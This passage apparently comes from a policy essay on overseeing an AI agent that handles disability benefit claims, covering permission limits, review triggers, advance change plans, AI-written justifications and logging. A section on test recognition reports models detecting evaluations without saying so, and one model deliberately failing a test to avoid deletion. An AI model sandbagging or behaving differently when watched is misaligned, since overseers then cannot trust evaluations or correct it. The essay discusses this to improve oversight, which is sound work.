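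The EU's AI Act contains a stronger deterrent to gradually expanding a system's use. An organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can legally become its "provider", with the much heavier duties of a developer. Once the relevant part of the Act applies, in December 2027, this could happen to an agency that bought a tool for writing letters and then used it to help decide who gets a benefit. Deployers must also update their fundamental rights assessments when they consider them out of date. Both rules depend on somebody at the agency noticing that the tool's use has changed.

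Singapore's guidance deals with agents more directly. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance what will prompt a review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance or new legal requirements. A reworded instruction might get a light check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full review. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might require an immediate new risk assessment. IMDA also suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to it, which would expose the batch approvals. It asks organisations to weigh the risks against the benefits at the start, and notes that conventional software may suit some jobs better. But the guidance is not binding, so the benefits agency could ignore all of it.

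Other regulators have begun to publish on agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes a note from France's data protection authority and lists work by its British and Spanish counterparts. Under a general GDPR rule, European agencies must already review a data protection impact assessment at least when the risk changes.

### Limits, levels and triggers

The agency could justify a class of decisions with fixed limits instead of justifying a system. In March it might write that the agent may ask claimants and doctors for any document on a list, but may not change the status of a claim. It could then accept a new model in April without writing a new justification, as long as the model still did well on the tests. Summaries, recommendations and closures would fall outside the limits, so each would need its own justification.

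The agency should build these limits into the agent's access rights. In advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA warns that people may bypass restrictions that exist only in an agent's instructions, or the agent may "forget" them. An agent that can't change a claim's status can't close the claim, however it interprets its instructions. The limits should also cover consequences. If the March justification had said that no claim may end because of an unanswered letter until a caseworker has checked the request, the November change would have clearly violated it.

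Another option is to set levels of permission according to how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can reverse it. Dayos, which sells office automation software, did this before letting an agent handle the company's own IT support requests. It also considered whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

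For the benefits agency, letters would be at the lowest level, and refusals, closures and stopped payments at the highest. The agency would have to give a new justification whenever it moved an action to a level with less review. The weak point is that the agency itself assigns actions to levels. Dayos classed requests for access to its systems as fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access does not undo what that person has already read. Dayos also hears quickly from an employee who can't log in, whereas a claimant may not realise for months that her claim has been closed.

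Neither limits nor levels would catch the batch approvals, since the agent was still formally allowed only to recommend. To catch them, the agency needs triggers based on what people do. For example, it could require a new justification if caseworkers' typical time on a file falls below five minutes. It also needs a trigger for errors. Suppose experienced officials decide 500 randomly chosen claims again each month. The agency expects the agent to have wrongly refused 20 of them (4%), and starts a review if the officials find 30 or more.

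With this threshold, the check would raise a false alarm about once every four years. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the check would detect it in the first month about 96% of the time. But it would miss a rise to 5%, which would mean another 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, in about four months out of five. The agency could detect smaller changes sooner by combining several months' results or paying for a larger sample.

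A new model can trigger a review only if the agency knows about it. The contract should require the vendor to give notice and to keep the old model running until the agency has finished its tests.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices whose makers wanted to keep improving the AI inside them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes each change, sets out the tests and pass marks, and assesses its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

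The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, and the device's intended use must stay the same. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new authorisation, and the FDA can seek to seize devices that differ from what it approved. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) confirm that the updated guidance of August 2025 still covers only specified changes. Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, perhaps because many devices rarely change or because their makers can't say in advance how they will.

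*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used to train it. Before release, the developers also had to confirm that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

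Holding every version to a fixed target prevents small declines from adding up, as they could if each version were compared only with the last one. Suppose the benefits agency accepted any new model whose rate of wrongful refusals was no more than half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's. After four replacements, wrongful refusals could rise from 4% to 6% of claims, or 2,000 more people a year, even though every model had passed.

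A plan of this kind would suit the new model in April. A reviewer could approve in advance any replacement that kept wrongful refusals at or below 4% and treated no group of claimants worse than before. Testing would take little work, because officials would already have carefully decided a set of past claims, and the agent could decide the same claims again in a day. No agency could ask forty caseworkers to redo those claims each time it changed their training. The agency would have to keep the test claims from the vendor and regularly replace some of them, so that nobody could tune a model to them.

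However, the comparison with medical devices is imperfect. The changes the FDA has in mind include retraining a model on more data of the same type. Replacing one general-purpose model with another changes everything at once, so the benefits agency could specify only the results it required, not the change itself. The plan also could not cover the other steps in the agent's year, because each gave the agent a different job. A plan that allowed the agent to "take on further tasks as confidence grows" would approve decisions that nobody had examined.

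An expiry date would catch some of what the other measures missed, but two years is too long for an agent that went from drafting letters to closing claims in ten months. Six months would be more sensible while its permissions are still growing. At each renewal, the reviewer should compare the agent's permissions with those in the last full justification rather than with last month's, because the change over one month will nearly always look small. But shorter approvals mean more renewals, and if caseworkers' managers must complete twenty a year, they will start copying the previous answers.

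The agency therefore shouldn't rely on expiry dates alone. It would do better to set strict limits on what the agent can do, plan in advance for new models, and set triggers for changes in human review that the limits and the plan wouldn't reveal.

### When the agent recognises a test

Most of these measures depend on testing, and AI models have become good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the UK AI Security Institute's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who looked for such disclosures would therefore usually find none.

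The ability has also spread quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. In one case, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a statement that its scenario was probably fictional.

A model that recognises a test may or may not change its behaviour. IAPS describes one that worked out the correct answers in a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless until someone deployed it. Even without trying to deceive anyone, the disability agent could perform better in tests than in use if it read every page of files that looked like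 tests but skimmed those that looked routine.

When the benefits agency runs the agent alongside its caseworkers, it can reduce this problem by hiding from the agent whether its decision will count. After launch, it can compare the test results with those of the monthly check on live claims. If the agent wrongly refused 3% of claims in tests and 5% in use, that difference alone should trigger a review. The agency should check its caseworkers in the same way, since people also take more care when they know they are being watched, and the human baseline could otherwise understate their usual error rate.

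Sampling reveals common mistakes but is less likely to reveal a rare, dangerous one, such as an agent using a password it was never meant to have. Developers therefore often have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. This reasoning can also help explain an agent's mistakes. When Google and Singapore's government tested agents on applications for social assistance, the agents often included personal details the applications didn't need. Their reasoning showed that they sometimes treated the details as relevant, or assumed they had to include everything, so the testers knew which instructions to tighten.

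Such methods may become less reliable. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, which might reveal awareness that the model never puts into words. A benefits agency could not do this work, so it would have to rely on the developer or a national institute for evidence about rare behaviour and concentrate on measuring what happens to its own claimants.

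### Reasons that cost nothing to write

AI can also write the justification. An official could give a model the vendor's brochure and Canada's questionnaire and receive fluent answers within minutes. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that AI might make American agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Decisions to automate could also become harder to explain and defend, particularly if the agency has to renew its justification every six months.

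A long, careful assessment used to be weak evidence that a person had spent time on the problem. Now it is almost none, because AI can write one. Producing it also doesn't require anyone to think through the decision, since a manager who has already chosen an agent can ask AI for ten pages of good arguments for that choice.

Banning AI from this work would be hard to enforce and would rule out some useful applications. A small agency could use a model to find alternatives it had overlooked, or to write the best case against its own plan. A regulator could use one to compare hundreds of assessments with each other and with agencies' records. In both cases, people could check what the AI produced.

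Reviewers should therefore give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. A benefits agency could give an auditor its pass marks before a trial, then hand over the claims as well as the results. If somebody had altered 5% of the results, an auditor who checked 50 at random would find at least one altered result about 92% of the time. Reviewers could also ask the official who signed the justification what it would cost to pay doctors a fee for returning forms on time, instead of using the agent. An official who signed whatever the model produced, without comparing the two options, would probably struggle to answer.

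### Logs, lawsuits and an off switch

A serious argument against a special duty to justify using agents is that a deployer can't anticipate in January what an agent will be doing in November, and AI can write the justification anyway. The state might protect people better by making deployers pay for the harm their agents do, keep complete logs, and be able to stop an agent at once. These measures apply to whatever the agent is doing now, and they don't delay an agent that helps people.

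The strongest part of this argument is that an agent can leave a far more complete record than a caseworker. IMDA recommends ensuring that nobody can delete the record of the agent's failures. If the agency discovers in June that the April model misreads a certain kind of scan, it can find every claim with such a scan and decide it again. If forty caseworkers had handled those claims, the agency might never learn which of them had made the same mistake. Logs would also expose the batch approvals by recording how many seconds each caseworker spent on a file.

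However, whoever monitors an agent has to know what to look for. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and prompt a human review, but that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A claimant who sued would face this difficulty if the agent's recorded reasoning did not show why it had refused her.

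Liability works best when the victim knows about the harm, can afford to sue and could recover enough to make suing worthwhile. A company that loses a million dollars because of a supplier's agent meets all three conditions, but a disabled person who has just lost her income may meet none. Suing a public body can be even harder. In England, for example, proving that a public body acted unlawfully does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

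An off switch limits the damage but does not repair it. At 100,000 claims a year, the agent handles about 400 claims each working day, so a fault the agency discovers after two weeks may have affected 4,000. The switch also helps little unless the agency has kept enough caseworkers to take over.

These protections are probably enough for letters and other actions that are easy to reverse, where a full justification would waste time. For refusals and stopped payments, the agency should have to justify each new permission, but this doesn't require a separate law for agents. An ordinary duty to justify would work if it applied to each kind of decision the agency hands over, whatever software it uses. The justification could also include the agency's plans for logging, compensation and shutting the agent down.

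The November closures show why an advance justification is still useful. Few of the 120 people would sue, because most would think they had missed a deadline. The logs would record a letter, thirty days without a reply and a closure, as the agency had instructed. A monthly check might find the mistake, but only if somebody had thought to include closed claims in the sample.
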